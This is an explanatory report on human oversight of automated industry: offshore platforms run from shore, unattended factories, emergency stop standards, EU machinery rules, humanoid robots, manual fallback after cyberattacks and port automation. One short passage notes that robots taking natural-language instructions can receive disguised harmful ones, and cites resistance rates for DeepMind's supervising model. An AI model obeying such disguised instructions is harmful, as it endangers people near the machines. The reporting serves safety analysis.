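Aker BP told the auditors that it had kept its safety functions separate. The company said its process shutdown system, which stops production when a reading crosses a limit, does not use the normal control system, and that its functions are kept out of the emergency shutdown system. The auditors also found a breach in the "Emergency Disconnect Function". Havtil's public summary does not explain this function or describe how each platform would respond to a lost link.

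Aker BP runs Ivar Aasen, a staffed platform, from a control room in Trondheim. Høier told Beckman that this experience had given the company confidence in operating from shore. When Havtil (2018) reviewed the plans for that control room, it found one breach of the regulations, also in the emergency shutdown system.

While Hugin A has a crew, people there can monitor the field and shut down their own platform by hand, using the buttons on board. If Aker BP later leaves the platform empty for weeks at a time and the link breaks, nobody will be able to intervene until the connection returns or a ship arrives.

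In the pressure vessel example, if the link is down when normal control fails, the operator cannot help, and the risk of a burst rises tenfold, from once in a million years to once in 100,000. That may be acceptable for a short time. If the safety instrumented system also needed the link, only the relief valve would be left, and the vessel would burst about once in 1,000 years. Aker BP can therefore do without its operators for a while, but only if the automatic protection on each platform works without anything from shore.

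Electricity is a harder case, because the platforms also get it from land. A single power failure could disturb the process offshore and damage communications at the same time, when the operators were most needed. Havtil warned that losing power or communications could directly affect the company's ability to monitor the platforms, control them and make them safe. It concluded that the safety functions at Yggdrasil must meet stricter requirements for robustness and independence.

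## Factories that run without workers on the floor

Fanuc, a Japanese maker of robots and machine controls, reportedly has a factory that can already run unattended for about four weeks at a time, which is how long Aker BP wants to leave an oil platform empty. Manufacturers call this "lights-out" production because machines don't need light. Assembly Magazine strictly defines a lights-out plant as one where no human hand touches the product at any stage. Xiaomi's phone factory in Beijing, which the press often calls a dark factory, does not meet that definition.

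### What runs unattended at Fanuc and Xiaomi

Fanuc announced in 2001 that it was producing without workers on the floor, after groundwork that began in the 1980s. Its robots made other robots and their motors, and assembled computer boards, according to Jerry Perez of Fanuc's American subsidiary in Machine Design's *Barely There*. Robots of that period mostly repeated movements that engineers had programmed, so this was conventional automation. Machine Design reports output of 50 robots a day and a longest unattended run of 30 days, but attributes both figures only to "one estimate". A vice president of the same subsidiary told Design World, another trade magazine, that Fanuc also turns off the heating and air conditioning.

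At 50 a day, a 30-day run would produce 1,500 robots. People would have to stock the parts beforehand or arrange automatic deliveries, service the machines so that they last the month, and find room for the finished robots. They would do this work before and after the run, when they could also change the programs or decide not to start a run.

Machining is easier to run unattended than assembly. Assembly Magazine notes that machining centres, which cut metal parts automatically, can already run overnight without workers. The metal stays clamped in a known position, while assembly involves loose parts that can jam or arrive at the wrong angle.

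Xiaomi's phone factory in Beijing is highly automated but still depends on people throughout the day. When it opened in February 2024, Xinhua's *China's Xiaomi opens new factory in Beijing* (2024) reported that robotic systems did most of the work, around the clock. Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, claims 100% automation of the "key processes", according to New Atlas. The company's figure for the whole production line is 81%, according to SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone*, which adds that people still supervise and maintain the plant. *Inside Xiaomi’s near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds* (Huy Duc, 2026) reports that workers also load components into the machines that fill the circuit boards and move assembled phones to the packaging equipment.

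Machines do the routine quality checks. They test up to 40 circuit boards at a time, then check each phone's water resistance, appearance, screen, camera and battery use. People still have to decide what counts as a pass and what to do with a bad batch. Xiaomi's software, which the company describes as AI, also changes production settings by itself. If the weather makes the glue thicker or thinner, for example, the software recalculates the pump pressure.

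Nobody approves each of these changes, so people are at most on the loop. At its capacity of 10 million phones a year, the factory makes roughly 1,140 an hour. If a wrong setting spread to all 11 lines and the tests missed it for eight hours, about 9,100 phones would have the fault, but Xiaomi could still hold them back or repair them. Factory operators often have much longer to correct a mistake than the Spanish grid's operators did, unless a machine is about to hit someone.

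### How an emergency stop works

An emergency stop lets a person halt dangerous machinery with a single action, usually by hitting a large red button. The international standard ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), sets out how it should work. The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires the button to be visible and quick to reach, and every workstation to have a control that stops some or all of the machine. If a machine has several control positions, using one locks out the others, except for their stop buttons.

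Each emergency stop button covers a fixed section of machinery, which may be one robot or a whole line. Engineers can design it to cut power to the motors immediately, or to use that power to brake the machine and cut it once the machine has stopped. The button must also stop any connected equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running.

ISO requires the emergency stop to override every other function in every operating mode. Otherwise, a fault in a robot's software could prevent a person from stopping it. The stop stays in effect until a person resets it, and resetting it must not start the machine, because someone may still be reaching inside.

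The standard also requires the button to be designed so that people can press it without first considering the effects. The operators at Yokkaichi who phoned to ask whether they could switch off the AI did not have that assurance.

Designers have to consider the effects of an emergency stop, because stopping everything can be dangerous. A magnetic clamp that loses power may drop a heavy part, and some brakes need power to hold. ISO therefore allows such equipment to keep operating, and the stop must not interfere with fire suppression or the release of a trapped person. Machines do not need an emergency stop if it would not reduce the risk. For instance, stopping the pump that cools a reactor after shutdown would add to the danger.

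In a factory with no workers on the floor, nobody is close enough to press a robot's stop button. People are in danger mainly when they come in to repair or restock something, and their main protection then is a guard with an interlocked gate. Opening the gate stops the machine, and if the machine takes time to slow down, a lock keeps the gate shut until it is safe to enter.

ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, calls an automatic stop of this kind a protective stop. Under the 2025 revision, a protective stop has to be more reliable than an emergency stop by default, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by standards committee member Matthias Umbreit. That makes sense because the protective stop may act every time someone enters, while the emergency button is a backup. Robot designers can choose a different level of reliability, but only after a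 more thorough risk assessment.

The revision also requires a "normal stop" for occasions such as the end of a shift, partly to discourage people from using the emergency button for routine stops. Robots must also have a reduced-speed function that limits them to 250 millimetres a second. At that speed, an arm half a metre from a person would take two seconds to reach them, which might give them time to step back. IDEC, a maker of industrial switches, also lists new clauses on cybersecurity and on local and remote control.

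On 7 September 2026 the EU listed the revised standard under its existing Machinery Directive. Manufacturers who follow the standard can presume that they meet the requirements it covers, but the directive expires in January 2027.

### The EU's rules for machines that change their behaviour

The Machinery Regulation replaces the directive on 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that follows European workplace safety. Its requirements cover conventional machines as well as those with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic". Manufacturers of self-evolving machines that operate with some autonomy must meet extra conditions:

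- The risk assessment has to include foreseeable changes in the machine's behaviour after its sale.
- The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and space.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.
- Software that performs a safety function must allow recording of its safety-related decisions, and the records must last for a year.
- Where relevant, the machine has to tell operators what it is going to do and why, in a form they can understand.

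No machine or operator may change the machine's settings or rules if that could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning. For example, a robot could learn a better grip, but not a faster approach that put people at risk. According to a European Parliament summary, an outside body must assess safety components that keep evolving through machine learning.

The Regulation's definitions do not include "self-evolving". The term clearly covers a robot that keeps learning in the factory. It is less clear whether the extra conditions also apply to a model that was trained beforehand and no longer changes, although its behaviour may be just as hard to predict.

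One of the general requirements addresses Bainbridge's concern about monitoring. Designers must reduce strain on operators as far as possible, including by avoiding "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". A company would struggle to meet this requirement if it employed someone to watch a reliable robot all day in case it failed.

A person can remotely supervise autonomous mobile machinery, such as a driverless vehicle that carries parts around a factory. According to HMS Networks, which sells industrial communications equipment, section 3.2.4 of the Regulation's third annex covers this role. The machine must send the supervisor information and alerts. The supervisor can stop it, restart it or bring it to a safe position, according to CEMA, which represents European makers of farm machinery. The machine must also stay in a defined area, using physical borders or obstacle detection.

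This supervisor is on the loop and depends on the machine's alerts, so if the alerts fail, the supervisor may not know that there is anything to stop. A lost connection must not create a hazard, and the machine must still carry out a stop command it has already received. The equipment on site has to be able to make itself safe, as on Aker BP's platforms.

The European Union has not finished its requirements for AI in machines. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which simplifies the bloc's AI rules, moves the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP reports that the European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add them. Until then, the Machinery Regulation's existing safety requirements apply, but manufacturers do not yet have official machinery standards for meeting them in machines that use AI.

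### General-purpose robots reach the production line

Most factory robots are fixed arms that repeat a programmed task. By 2026 some manufacturers were also using humanoid robots for routine production work. AI models control these robots, which can learn different jobs without a programmer specifying every movement.

Google DeepMind announced one of the best-known trials on 10 November. Apollo 2, a humanoid robot made by the US company Apptronik, used DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 model to work on active Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. It took loose metal brackets from bins and placed them in trays in the order each car needed, with 96% success, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026). The robot corrected some mistakes by itself. DeepMind described the result as a pilot test and has released the model only to its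 robotics partners. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) describes the work as repetitive and physically tiring, and says that using robots for it frees technicians for more complex assembly.

Neither article explains whether the 96% is a share of brackets or of whole trays. If it is a share of brackets and a tray holds ten, only about 66% of trays would be right without further correction. If it is a share of trays, the robot is far closer to doing the job unattended.

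Xiaomi has published a longer record from its car factory, though the company is the only source. In March 2026 its humanoid robot fitted nuts for three hours without help, succeeding 90.2% of the time and keeping up with a 76-second production cycle (Soha's *Robot hình người Xiaomi tự lắp ráp ô tô điện*). Four months later the success rate was 98%, one percentage point below a human worker's, according to Soha's *Kỷ nguyên mới của công nghiệp ô tô*. By November the latest robot had completed its first eight-hour shift, sorting covers for the sides of car consoles, and met the day's production target (Gasgoo's *Xiaomi Discloses Dual-Line Robotics Progress*, 2026).

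An eight-hour shift at the nut station has about 380 cycles. If the success rate applies to each cycle, the improvement cut failures from about 37 to 8 a shift.

Other companies plan to deploy more robots. The British company Humanoid expects to install 1,000 to 2,000 at plants owned by the German supplier Schaeffler by 2032. The first phase starts in December 2026 and includes handling boxes (Reuters, *Humanoid to deploy up to 2,000 robots at Schaeffler plants*, 2026). Tesla has begun producing its Optimus humanoid in California and could ship some to customers in 2027 (Owens, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*, 2026).

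Humanoid robots also complicate the emergency stop. Xiaomi's robot recalculates its movements in less than a millisecond to control its whole body. A two-legged robot that suddenly loses power can no longer make such adjustments and can fall on someone. A safer design might make the robot crouch or hold still before cutting the power. The company Humanoid makes robots with wheels, which largely avoid the problem.

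A robot that takes instructions in ordinary language could receive harmful ones in disguise. In DeepMind's tests, the language model that supervises its robot's decisions resisted 99.5% of such attempts, compared with 82% for an earlier model. The stop button should not depend on the supervising model, since people may need it when an attempt succeeds.

### Which jobs could these robots take over?

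Some of the jobs that remain at Xiaomi's phone factory, such as loading components and moving finished phones, resemble work that humanoids are learning elsewhere. At ZhaoFeng, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings, 15 humanoids load and unload machines. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that they succeed more than 98% of the time, but each takes 35 to 40 seconds for a task that a skilled person finishes in about 15. They needed around 15,000 practice grasps before they could hold the parts steadily.

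Even small failure rates keep people busy. A robot that takes 40 seconds per attempt makes 90 attempts an hour. If 2% fail, 15 robots produce 27 failures an hour, or about one every two minutes. Unless the robots recover from most of these themselves, someone has to stay nearby, and the factory cannot run unattended for 30 days.

Repairs are harder because they involve small parts in awkward places. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports July results for the model before 2.5. With five-fingered hands, the robot unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time but screwed one in only 36% of the time. A maintenance robot with those skills could be more reliable at taking a machine apart than at reassembling it. With simpler two-fingered grippers, the model scored 89.6% on precise insertion.

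| Job people still do | Closest robot ability in 2026 | What people would still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying parts and moving products | 96% success at Mercedes-Benz, over 98% at ZhaoFeng | Clear failures and handle the fastest work |
| Switching to a new product | ZhaoFeng's robots handle more than 10 types of part | Set up and check the new process |
| Repairing machines | Good at some insertion tasks, weak at screwing in a bulb | Most delicate repairs |
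| Finding faults | DeepMind's language model helps researchers work out from video why a task failed | Confirm the cause and choose a remedy |
| Restarting after an emergency stop | A robot could turn or pull the button | Make the reset, because ISO 13850 requires a deliberate human action |

The table could soon be out of date. DeepMind reports that version 2.5 succeeds 30% to 100% more often than earlier versions, depending on the task. A 100% improvement on the bulb task would raise its success rate from 36% to 72%. City News Service reports that humanoid robots are not expected to take over wiring, welding, painting or polishing in car production for at least eight years, but Xiaomi needed only four months to remove most of the failures at its nut station.

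Supplying parts to machines will likely be automated first, because robots already do similar work and companies have the most to gain from automating repetitive jobs. The people who load parts notice strange noises, smells and leaks, and they can stop feeding a machine that seems faulty. A company that replaces them would need sensors to detect these signs and someone with the authority to act on them. Repair will probably take longer to automate, but an economy that needs no human labour would have to automate it too.

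## Running by hand after a cyberattack

Factory workers who can load, repair and restart machines still need to know what to make and where the parts are, and most companies keep that information on computers. Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), a British carmaker, built no cars for five weeks after a cyberattack in 2025, although its factories were physically intact. Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer, kept its smelters running by hand after an attack in 2019. Conventional business software, not AI, failed at both companies and at Asahi, a Japanese brewer that went back to paper and fax in 2025. An attack on Polish energy sites in December 2025 damaged conventional industrial controls.

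### Norsk Hydro in 2019

The cyberattack on Norsk Hydro began on the evening of 18 March and hit the IT systems behind most of the company's activities, according to BusinessLIVE's *Aluminium producer Norsk Hydro shuts several plants after cyberattack* (2019). Hydro switched its large smelters in Norway, Qatar and Brazil to manual operation and shut several extrusion plants, which turn aluminium into parts for carmakers and builders.

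Hydro's own account, *2019*, says that its extrusion business had the worst operational problems and financial losses. The businesses that produce alumina, smelt and roll aluminium, and generate electricity kept output close to normal through labour-intensive manual procedures.

The nature of the work probably explains much of this difference. A smelter passes an electric current continuously through rows of pots of molten material, and workers draw off the metal. Their work is much the same every day, whoever buys the aluminium. An extrusion plant heats a solid bar and pushes it through a shaped opening called a die. Each order has its own shape, alloy and length, so a crew that can work the press by hand still needs the order details. Smelter operators also have a strong reason to keep going, because the metal solidifies in the pots if the current stops for more than a few hours.

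Two days after the attack, Hydro's extrusion plants were running at about half capacity worldwide, according to Argus' *Hydro extruding still hobbled by cyber attacks* (2019). Hydro kept delivering to customers from its stocks. The attack hit some areas harder than others, so the type of work may not fully explain the gap between smelting and extrusion.

Staff and outside specialists worked around the clock to check and clean every PC and server, and Hydro rebuilt the encrypted ones from backups. The company could take the time to be thorough because most of its businesses were still producing.

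### Jaguar Land Rover in 2025

JLR responded to a cyberattack by shutting down all its systems worldwide (JLR, 2025), which its *Annual Report 2026* (2026) describes as a precaution. Managers could therefore stop the computers, but the factories could not work without them. Autocar reported in mid-September that JLR had not built a car anywhere since 1 September.

The shutdown also affected companies outside JLR. Supply Chain Digital's *How JLR’s Hack Reshaped Thinking on Supply Chain Resilience* reports that suppliers could not see production schedules or send parts without JLR's central database, and that dealers could not register new cars. Even workers who could assemble a car without a computer would soon have run out of parts.

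JLR first hoped to restart its production lines on 24 September, but by 25 September it had restored only some supporting functions (JLR, *Statement on Cyber Incident*, 2025). It could process more invoices, which let it start paying overdue bills, and the centre that supplies spare parts to dealers was returning to full operation. Manufacturing restarted in stages from 8 October. JLR planned to reopen a body shop, a paint shop and the logistics centre that supplies its factories first, and the assembly lines in Slovakia and at Solihull in England shortly afterwards (JLR, 2025). Production returned to normal in mid-November, about 11 weeks after the attack.

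JLR's UK plants typically make around 1,000 cars a day (Hallam, 2025, *Jaguar cyberattack the UK's most expensive to date*). The stoppage covered 27 weekdays, so the UK plants alone may have missed production of about 27,000 cars, not counting losses during the slow restart.

JLR delivered 59,200 vehicles to dealers from October to December, 43.3% fewer than a year earlier (JLR, 2026). Sales to customers fell by only 25.1%, partly because dealers had cars in stock. Quarterly revenue fell by 39% to £4.5 billion, though JLR was also phasing out older Jaguar models and selling into a weaker Chinese market (JLR, 2026).

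Other companies bore much of the cost. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, an independent British body, estimated that the attack cost the UK economy £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations, Hallam reports. According to BusinessCloud, the modelled range was £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, and most of the loss was in manufacturing output. The centre published its estimate in October, before it knew how quickly JLR would recover. JLR introduced a £500 million financing scheme so that qualifying suppliers could get cash as soon as JLR scheduled production. By then Unite, a trade union, had claimed that the supply chain was close to collapse.

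### Asahi's orders by phone and fax

Asahi's computers failed at about 7:00 a.m. on 29 September 2025. Four hours later, staff disconnected the network and isolated the main data centre, according to Asahi Group Holdings' *Measures to Prevent Recurrence of System Disruption by a Cyberattack* (2026). They cut the links between about 300 sites and suspended the backup system to protect the stored copies. These steps contained the damage but left employees unable to reach any business systems in the data centre.

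The attack on Asahi did not directly affect its brewing systems. Many breweries still stopped because the company could not process or ship orders, Drinks Intel reports. On 1 October Asahi began handling orders manually, which allowed some production to resume. Employees took orders by telephone, wrote them out by hand or visited customers, then faxed the shipping instructions, according to The Independent.

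Most office workers can take an order by phone, so the main limit was probably the volume of orders. Suppose a distributor receives 2,000 electronic orders a day and each takes 10 minutes to process by hand. Ten clerks working eight hours can handle 480, or 24% of them. The distributor can sell more than 24% of its usual volume if it gives priority to large orders and offers fewer products. Asahi restricted its range, and in December its beer company was shipping 107 items, its soft drinks company 350 and its food company 944.

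Estimates of how much Asahi shipped differ widely. A spokesperson put shipments at 10% of normal in November, according to Insurance Journal (2025). But Asahi reported October to December revenue at just over 80% of the previous year's level for beer, around 70% for soft drinks and around 90% for food. The 10% may describe only part of the business. The revenue figures are a better guide to the whole quarter, which included most of a month after electronic ordering returned on 2 and 3 December.

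Delivery times returned to normal by February 2026, and Asahi was shipping all its products again by April. Jiji Press' *Asahi Group's Net Profit Falls 36.7 Pct in 2025* puts the total impact at nearly 40 billion yen. The Independent reports that one ramen chain was prepared to switch to other beers if Asahi's ran out. Asahi kept trading by phone and fax, but a brewer that cannot deliver for months may lose customers permanently.

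### Polish wind, solar and heat plants

On 29 December 2025, during a period of snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers tried to destroy equipment at Polish energy sites. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, one of the country's national cybersecurity teams, describes attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms and a large plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. Security software detected and blocked the attack on the heating plant.

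Each wind or solar farm connects to the grid through a substation, which usually has no staff. A controller there sends readings to the local grid company and carries out the company's remote commands. The attack disabled these controllers. The farms kept generating electricity, but the grid companies lost contact with them and could no longer operate the substations remotely.

Unlike JLR's factories, the Polish generators kept running, but the grid companies could not control them. To reduce a farm's output, they would have had to contact its owner or send someone. A technician on site might not have had working equipment, because some substations lost the computers that display their condition locally. In two cases the attack also disabled relays that detect faults and isolate equipment, so generation continued without part of its automatic protection.

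CERT Polska says the attack did not threaten the stability of the national grid, and that losing the output of all 30 farms would not have either. This was because of the size of the farms and the state of the grid at the time. An attack on many more sites could leave grid companies without enough controllable generation, particularly if voltage or frequency was already abnormal.

The attackers did interrupt a smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes what happened there:

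- At about 7:00 a.m. the controllers for a steam turbine and a water treatment system came under attack. Both systems stopped, which interrupted the combined production of heat and electricity.
- At about 7:30 staff began to recover the plant. They reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups.
- The attackers remained in the plant's network until about 10:10, so for more than two and a half hours staff were repairing equipment that an intruder might have attacked again.

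The outage was short, and no customer lost heat or power. CERT Polska credits the operators' quick response. They restored the turbine's automation instead of running it by hand, so they needed usable backups and people who knew how to load them. A heating network also gives staff some time, because the buildings and the water in the pipes cool slowly.

The operators managed this without knowing the cause. Contractors were doing maintenance at the plant, and the company assumed that one of them had made a mistake. It told CERT Polska about the outage only for information, and the agency suspected an attack because it knew of other attacks that day. The repair also erased records that investigators needed, because it involved resetting the controllers. Staff who must restore a service quickly may not have time to preserve evidence unless they have practised doing both.

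### What made a fallback possible

| Operation | What failed | What people did | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydro's smelters | Company IT | Used manual procedures | Close to normal |
| Hydro's extrusion plants | Company IT | Restarted in stages and delivered from stock | About half after two days |
| JLR's factories | All systems, which JLR shut down itself | Restored the systems before restarting | None for five weeks |
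| Asahi's distribution | Ordering and shipping | Used phone, paper and fax | Around 70% to around 90% of the previous year's revenue, October to December |
| Polish wind and solar farms | Remote control and monitoring | No action needed to keep generating | Unchanged |
| Smaller Polish heat plant | Turbine and water treatment controls | Reloaded programs from backups | Short outage, no customers cut off |

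A company that switches off its servers after a cyberattack loses access to any procedures stored on them. To run the plant by hand, staff must either remember the procedures or have them on paper or on a device that is never connected to the network. Staff at Hydro's smelters must have had at least one of these options. People who worked at a plant before it became highly automated are especially useful, because they may know the manual method and remember which readings matter. When they retire, the company loses that knowledge, as ENEOS expects to at its chemical plant.

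Staff also need controls they can reach. At the Polish heat plant, staff could work on the controllers directly, but the wind and solar substations usually had nobody on site. Manual work is easiest when the process is slow and repetitive. Crews at a smelter or heating plant have hours before some kinds of failure become serious, and Asahi could delay a delivery for a day without endangering anyone. Operators had no such time during the final collapse of the Spanish grid.

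Running by hand also usually takes more people. Suppose a plant employs 20 operators and needs 4 at a time when its computers work and 10 when they don't. Covering the whole day by hand in two 12-hour shifts would require all 20 to work every day. They might manage that for a week, but even a skilled and willing crew could not keep it up for the 11 weeks that JLR's production took to return to normal.

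### Why just-in-time production makes this harder

In just-in-time production, parts arrive shortly before workers need them, so the factory pays for little storage and ties up little money in stock. This requires a constant exchange of information with suppliers. If a car is due to have a black steering wheel and heated seats, those parts have to reach the line when workers are ready to fit them.

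Staff cannot easily replace that exchange with paper. Suppose a company builds 1,000 cars a day, each with 300 parts that vary with the customer's choices, and a clerk needs 20 seconds to look up and write down each part. The work would take about 1,670 hours a day, or more than 200 clerks on eight-hour shifts. They would also need a list of the cars on order, which might be on the disabled computers. A factory could reduce the work by building hundreds of identical cars, but only if it had the right parts and somebody had decided in advance which version to build.

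Stock gives people time. Hydro supplied customers from its stocks of finished products, and JLR's dealers sold cars they already had. A commentator in Fleetpoint's *Jaguar Land Rover's cyber-attack stoppage enters third week* argued that the savings from lean supply disappear overnight when digital systems fail, and that small suppliers suffer most.

But extra stock alone would not have kept JLR running. If a carmaker uses £20 million of parts a day and keeps five extra days' worth, it ties up £100 million. At an annual cost of 8%, that is £8 million a year before storage. The parts would last only 5 of the 27 weekdays that JLR lost, and workers would still need to know which parts to fit. Stock is most useful when a company also has a simple way to keep ordering and building, or can restore its systems within days.

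### Do operators keep the skills?

Bainbridge argued that operators lose manual skills when a machine normally does the work. These cases are only weak evidence for or against this. Hydro's smelters maintained their output in 2019, so enough people there could still follow the manual procedures. But these crews may have made more mistakes or taken longer over each task than crews did before automation, and nobody compared the two. The extrusion plants' lower output is not evidence of lost skill, because they had lost different information and some sites had suffered more damage.

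At Asahi, the manual tasks were simple, but there were too many of them. JLR did not build cars by hand, so its stoppage doesn't show whether its workers could have. In Poland, the operators had to reload a controller's program, a modern skill that maintenance staff may use more often than a fully manual method. Deskilling could therefore be a serious problem in a chemical plant where operators have to judge how far to open a valve, but matter much less in a warehouse where workers have to copy an order.

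To measure the loss of skill, a company would have to test the same operators repeatedly. Every six months, it could ask a crew to control a simulated process by hand and record how long they took to stabilise it and how often it crossed a limit. Comparing crews that practised between tests with crews that did not would show whether drills help. The company would have to run the tests without warning, since people who prepare for a test may do better than they would in an emergency.

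A drill maintains only the skills people practise in it. Spain's black-start power stations had passed tests of starting alone, but some became unstable when they had to supply customers. Asahi plans regular drills for recovering its computers, and Asahi Group Holdings' *Investigation Results and Future Measures on Cyberattack Data Exposure* (2025) commits the company to redesigning its business continuity plans. Recovery drills could shorten the next outage, but staff would also need to practise taking and shipping orders without the computers, and a two-hour exercise would not show whether they could keep that up for two months.

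### Preparing to run in isolation

JLR and Asahi each cut off their own systems to limit a cyberattack. Managers can make that decision much sooner if they know the business can keep operating afterwards. If they expect cutting off systems to stop all production, they have a reason to wait for more evidence while the attackers do further damage.

CERT Polska's August 2026 advice tells energy companies to treat mobile data networks they do not control as no safer than the internet, to allow only the connections the plant needs, and to include these links in security exercises. The advice covers keeping intruders out and detecting them, but not how to run a plant with the links cut.

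But a company that follows this advice has to list its outside connections and decide what each is for, and it can use the same list to plan for isolation. For example, if a heat plant receives its output targets from the grid company over a data link, the two companies can agree in advance on a default target and a phone number. The plant can then disconnect the link for a day in mild weather, when a mistake would do little harm, and see what else stops working.

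## Container ports and the US dockworkers' contract

A company can fall back on manual work only if it still employs enough people who know how to do it. At container ports on the US East and Gulf coasts, a union contract that runs until 2030 partly determines how many such people remain. It bans some kinds of automation and requires an operator for every new yard crane at busy times. The dockworkers' union negotiated these rules to protect jobs, but some of them also give people control over the machines.

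### How a container moves through an automated terminal

Ship-to-shore cranes are the tall cranes that lift containers on and off ships. The Maasvlakte II terminal in Rotterdam was the first in the world to operate them remotely, according to gCaptain's *Watch Remotely Operated Cargo Ops at Maasvlakte II*. An incoming container goes through four steps:

1. Workers on the ship undo the rods and locks that hold the container in place, a job called lashing when they fasten them.
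2. An operator in a control room uses a ship-to-shore crane with no cab to lower the container onto a battery-powered vehicle.
3. The vehicle, which can carry two containers, drives itself to the yard and leaves them on a rack.
4. An automated yard crane, which runs on rails above the stacks, takes the container to its next location.

Most of this is conventional automation, in which machines carry out moves that the terminal's software assigns. People plan the work, repair the equipment and deal with exceptions, such as a container the crane can't grip. Remote operators depend on cameras for information. At a terminal in Busan, South Korea, they can watch from many angles and see diagrams of the loading sequence, according to Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Remotely Operated Crane, Busan Container Terminal (BCT)*.

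Self-driving vehicles replace tractor drivers, the largest group of workers in a conventional gang. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Labor Requirement in Conventional versus Fully Automated Terminals* assumes that such a gang has eight tractor drivers, four people directing traffic under the crane, two crane operators and a signalman.

Automated yard cranes need far fewer operators than ship-to-shore cranes. ABB, which makes crane control systems, says one person can supervise about 25 automated stacking cranes because the job is now mostly handling exceptions. A ship-to-shore crane usually has its own operator because many of its tasks still need manual intervention. These are ABB's general figures, and ratios may differ between terminals.

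The US dockworkers' union, a critic of the technology, claims that 95% of yard crane work is fully automated, Recycling Today reports. This is the best available clue to how often people step in. If it means that 5% of moves need a person, an operator covering 25 cranes that each make 15 moves an hour would get about 19 requests an hour. At two minutes each, they would take about 38 minutes. If bad weather doubled the share of moves that needed help, each hour's requests would take 75 minutes to handle, and cranes would have to wait. A stopped yard crane can usually wait safely, so the main problem would be delay.

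### The 2024 strike

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) represents dockworkers from Maine to Texas, and the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX) bargains for shipping lines and terminal operators. In June 2024 the ILA suspended contract talks after it found a gate in Mobile, Alabama, that processed trucks without union labour, according to The Loadstar's *ILA suspends Master Contract talks over alleged automation use at Mobile*.

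The union went on strike on 1 October and shut the ports for three days. The two sides then agreed on a 62% pay rise over six years and gave themselves until 15 January to settle the dispute over automation. Talks broke down again in November, when employers proposed more semi-automated yard cranes. The union said it accepted new technology "only when a human being remains at the helm", according to FreshFruitPortal's *ILA halts negotiations with USMX over automation* (2024). In December President-elect Donald Trump backed the union, arguing in a statement quoted by Fortune (2024) that the savings from automation were far smaller than the harm to American workers.

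Fortune (2025) reports that the union and employers reached a deal on 8 January 2025, and that nearly 99% of the union members who voted approved it. According to Lloyd's List (2025), employers had given up their demands on automation in exchange for new wording on technology.

### What the contract says about automation

USMX's *Master Contract* runs until 30 September 2030. Article XI covers new technology:

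| Technology | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fully automated terminals and container-handling equipment | Banned |
| Remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes | Banned |
| Yard cranes already in use | Keep their current staffing |
| New yard cranes | May be remote, but an operator must control the cargo's movement to and from ships and trucks; at least one operator per machine when the terminal is serving both |
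| Other new technology | Needs agreement on staffing and job protection, or a procedure that can end in arbitration |
| Minor technology that does not affect jobs or hours | Can skip the procedure if both sides' committee chairs agree |

The contract defines "fully-automated" as "devoid of human interaction", which makes the first ban narrower than it looks. CBS News' *Dockworkers and port operators strike labor deal, again dodging strike* uses the term for terminals where machines handle both horizontal and vertical movement, and counts three in the United States, all in Los Angeles and Long Beach. People still work at those terminals, so the ILA contract, read literally, might not ban them. A copy of Maasvlakte II would break the contract mainly because of its remote ship-to-shore cranes.

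The previous contract also banned full automation, according to S&P Global (2023). The rule of one operator per new yard crane has more practical effect. Before the deal, a US dockworker in an office could operate several of these cranes at once, the Journal of Commerce (2024) reported.

An employer that wants new technology must notify the union before buying it and explain its effects on safety, productivity and staffing. Local negotiators have 120 days to agree, and can include a demonstration of up to 30 days. If they fail, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the matter. If the committee also fails, the dispute goes to arbitration within another 30 days, and the arbitrator must rule within 30 days after the hearing ends. The process can take about seven months plus the length of the hearing. Each decision applies to a single port or terminal.

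The union can delay new technology under this procedure but can't always prevent it, because the arbitrator's decision is binding. The 2018 contract, as quoted in LaRocco's *Reality Check* (2025), required both parties to agree on job protection and staffing before employers introduced semi-automated equipment. The World Socialist Web Site (2025), a left-wing critic of the union's leaders, argues that the new process will manage the gradual introduction of automation instead of stopping it. But the ILA's president, Harold Daggett, claimed "full protection against automation" in the ILA's *International Longshoremen’s Association and United States Maritime Alliance Officially Sign Historic Six-Year*.

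The West Coast dockworkers' union, by contrast, has let employers automate terminals since 2008 in return for guaranteed pay and training, according to the employers' summary, Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA-ILWU Contract*. The union also kept the right to maintain and repair present and future cargo equipment. It won a dispute over planning work in November 2025, when an arbitrator ruled that union clerks at Pier 400, one of the three automated terminals, must apply and remove the codes that group containers in the yard, according to ILWU Local 63's *Local 63 Wins Yard Planning Arbitration at APMT Pier 400*. These rules protect people's access to planning and repair at terminals where machines lift and move the containers.

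### Productivity and safety

Employers argue that automated yards create work by letting a port grow. USMX's *Port Modernization and Investment in Technology* (2024) describes a terminal, once able to handle 775,000 containers, where volume and hours worked both nearly doubled after it installed modern yard cranes. But terminals often make several improvements at once. According to a trade article reposted by Cello Square, a terminal in Virginia added 26 yard cranes and four ship-to-shore cranes in the same expansion, so the yard cranes can't account for all of its extra capacity.

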